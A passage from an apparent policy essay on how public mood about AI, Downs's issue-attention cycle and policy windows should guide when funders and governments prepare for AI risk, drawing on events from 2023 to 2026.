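Another group holds that past hype is a reason to discount what people now say about AI. For example, the computer chess champion that Herbert Simon predicted arrived thirty years late, and companies still have a financial motive to exaggerate. *Dream machine* (2026) applies a similar argument to fear, attributing most of the public panic to news outlets and online platforms that earn money by holding people's attention. On this view, journalists overlook practical problems such as privacy and copyright and write about human extinction instead.

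This is a good reason to give little weight to excited or frightened talk, but not to discount test results, because a newspaper's need for readers doesn't affect how long a task a model can complete. Anyone who discounts the talk only because of famous failures will also discount it too much, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 were, on average, roughly right about which specific tasks AI would manage by early 2023. And the media explanation doesn't account well for alarm among people who work with the systems every day, though they may frighten one another.

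The opposite complaint is that institutions deferred to general opinion and so prepared too late. After attending a 2015 conference where many people were worried about AI, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article criticising them. He reasoned that if the danger were real, insurers, banks and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing for it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now calls this a plain mistake, because those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, later did much to found the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

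Matthews now gives much more credence to the people who took AI seriously early. But his examples are partly selected from people who turned out to be right, and he acknowledges that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, made some very bad predictions. He also works for the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. His experience is better evidence against treating silence as reassurance than for trusting any particular group.

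Even that grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, may have been too complacent. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claims that as late as 2020 its funding was determined by a median estimate of about thirty years until human-level AI and a risk of ruin of about 10% or less. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. One researcher, who had worked at a centre Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that those figures roughly described its views. But he thought they had made little difference to its technical grants, because people almost always choose to prepare for the early scenarios, which they have a better chance of influencing. He added that the organisation had put serious money behind the possibility of AI within two decades when nearly everyone else dismissed it.

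If he is right, a funder whose median date is much too late can still pay for useful work in time, provided it spends according to the range of plausible dates and not only the most likely one. Yudkowsky's charge is harder to answer for public advocacy. The researcher did not know how willing Open Philanthropy was to pay for publicity about shorter timelines. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that openness would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Anyone who judged expert opinion by public statements that year would have thought these people were less worried than they were.

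### Timing and opportunity

Mood is a much better guide to what governments will agree to do. The political scientist John Kingdon held that a proposal makes progress when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* describes these three conditions as streams, and Kingdon called the short period when they coincide a policy window. Public mood affects whether people recognise a problem and whether the politics are favourable, but it can't supply a solution. Leo Szilard, for example, proposed secrecy about nuclear research five years before the war made American journals willing to adopt it.

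A funder should therefore estimate when AI might become dangerous separately from what the public and politicians would support this year. A wave of alarm might raise the estimated chance of dangerous AI by a given date from 20% to 23%, while increasing political support from almost none to enough to pass a new law.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how Americans lose interest in problems they have not solved. The long extracts in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) set out five stages:

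1. A problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that something can be done quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot and would hurt some who benefit from the present arrangement.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes their attention.
5. The problem returns to the news only now and then, but the organisations set up to deal with it survive.

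Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if it harmed only a minority, if powerful groups or the majority benefited from its causes, and if it was no longer exciting. The fifth stage matters most for planning, because what people build while attention is high can keep working after attention fades.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this idea on 2,071 cases from 1933 to 1982 in which the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In the five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The comparison is rough because the last "decade" ran for twelve and a half years, which is enough to explain the small increase in transport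 but not the large one in welfare. The counts also don't measure whether the organisations achieved anything.

Attention to a problem can fade because the problem has eased, not only because people are bored with it. *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) argues that Americans worry less about air and water pollution partly because laws reduced it. Falling concern about AI could likewise mean that safety measures had worked, so interpreting it also requires a record of AI incidents.

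### AI policy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 AI policy looked much like Downs's second stage. Public concern jumped in the first half of the year. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models.

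The tone had changed by February 2025, when France hosted the next full summit of leaders in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement, though Britain's complaint was that the statement said too little about national security. Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

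The public was still as concerned as before in Pew's polls, so this was not quite the cycle Downs described. A change of government in Washington, competition with China and the hope of economic growth explain the new tone better than public boredom does. METR's time horizons show that AI had not slowed down either. The Paris summit was therefore a sign that a policy window had closed, but not that the danger was receding.

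American states moved in the other direction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a narrower law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Both governors signed within months of GPT-5's disappointing launch, so the slump in expectations did not stop those states from passing laws. Their legislators had already been arguing over drafts for a year or more.

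By autumn 2026 voters were acting on their dislike of data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies rely on. On 3 November voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict them, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The issue also featured in campaigns for higher office. In Texas, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium and the winning Senate candidate wanted to end a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion.

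These votes created a better opportunity for some policies than for others. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and the local economy. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented giving billions to data centres while officials closed schools for lack of money. A safety campaigner could not assume that voters with these concerns would also support tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

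Trump's position changed less than the headlines suggested. In September he played down the need for checks and said that "whoever wins AI wins", but he also accepted some regulation, saying "we can put guardrails". In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) described him as open to guardrails. Campaigners could cite either statement when asking for a meeting, but neither committed the government to a particular rule or placed a new obligation on companies.

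Britain changed course more clearly. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that people should be able to detect and stop AI that goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts should be able to check their work, and that AI should benefit the public. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for purposes that included testing advanced AI and defending public services from cyberattacks.

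The AI Security Institute, set up after the alarm of 2023 and renamed in the cooler mood of 2025, had briefed Burnham on the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Biden's order lasted only fifteen months, but the institute outlived the enthusiasm that created it and could still advise a prime minister, so it fits Downs's fifth stage well.

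If Downs is right, the drawbacks of these promises will soon become more obvious. Independent checks may delay products, and a country that slows its companies may fear losing business to one that does not. But AI differs from the problems Downs studied. He thought problems were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, whereas the possible harm from AI grows as models become more capable. New models and incidents may also keep the subject exciting, so public attention could return more often than it did to poverty or pollution.

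### What public concern can reveal about harms

One objection to treating mood only as a political opportunity is that worried people may have noticed real problems. Residents near data centres see their electricity bills and hear the generators next door. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over such problems for years before the November votes. Such opposition fits Martin Bauer's comparison of resistance with pain.

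Some researchers want to use news coverage for the same purpose. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines which harms the media in different countries treat as most important, so that risk assessments can reflect more than the views of specialists. It also notes that the media strongly influence opinion about new technologies that people have little experience of. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studies how coverage of AI risks varies by country and politics. When two newspapers in the same country emphasise different dangers, the difference probably reflects their politics more than the technology.

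The objection is therefore strongest for harms that people experience themselves. If a thousand households complain about their bills, the complaints contain a lot of information, even if the neighbours talk to one another. When a thousand people fear human extinction because they read the same article, their fear adds little evidence beyond the article's own, though the article may be right. A government should check both the bills and the article's evidence. It would learn little from either concern about how fast AI is improving.

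### Preparing too early or too late

Preparing early wastes money if the technology takes longer than expected or turns out differently. Someone who had spent the 1980s making expert systems safe would have learned little about neural networks. Early rules can also go out of date. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied mainly to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, a threshold that becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. If campaigners repeatedly warn of a danger that doesn't arrive, people may stop listening to them.

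Preparing too late can do far more harm than preparing too early, because some work can't be hurried. A government can double a research budget quickly, but researchers need years to gain experience. Preparing too early is often easier to correct. For example, regulators relaxed the Asilomar rules on genetic engineering within a few years.

A funder can compare the expected costs of the two errors. Suppose that starting a research programme now would waste $6 million if no takeoff came within five years, and that waiting would forgo $50 million in benefits if one did. At a 20% chance of takeoff, the expected cost is $10 million for waiting (20% of $50 million) and $4.8 million for starting now (80% of $6 million). If a slump in mood lowers the chance to 16%, the expected costs are about $8 million and $5 million, so the funder should still start. The decision would change only if the chance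 fell below about 11%.

The $50 million is the weak point, because nobody knows how much a given programme would reduce the harm. Someone who puts a large enough value on preventing human extinction can justify almost any expense, however small the chance that the work helps. The funder should therefore also ask whether a project would be useful on several timelines, and whether it could do damage if the forecast were wrong. Better methods for detecting deception in AI models would pass both tests more easily than an indefinite ban that a government could not enforce.

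### Work that can and can't wait for public support

Some safety work needs a favourable public mood and some needs only money and time. The table gives a rough division.

| Work | Can it wait for public support? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on understanding and controlling AI models | No | Results take years, and private donors can pay for them |
| Regular tests of capability and safety | No | Companies withdraw old models, so missed results are hard to recover |
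| Training researchers and inspectors | No | Experience takes years to acquire |
| Drafting laws, technical standards and emergency rules | No | A policy window may close before new drafts are ready |
| Passing binding laws and requiring inspections | Usually has to | Legislators need votes and must overcome opposition |
| International agreements | Usually have to | Several governments must be willing at once |

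When people grow pessimistic about AI's progress, a funder should keep paying for the work in the first four rows, and may want to spend more. Other donors may leave, as investors do in a slump, and projects that need several more years of funding are then most likely to collapse. When alarm rises, money may become easier to find from other sources, and the funder can do more good by helping governments use drafts and test results that already exist.

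Researchers have less reason to change what they do. Yudkowsky says people who plan to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can devise with current technology, and should publish it even if it isn't good enough. This keeps them from using uncertainty as a permanent excuse and gives others something to criticise.

Governments should use periods of high concern to create safeguards that will last after the concern fades, such as a testing institute with its own staff and budget or a law that is harder to cancel than a presidential order. They can also set up the kind of alarm Grace describes by agreeing in advance which test results or incidents will trigger an inspection. The G20 presidency gives Britain a deadline. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting,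 in Miami, so that other governments have something definite to discuss while they are still paying attention.
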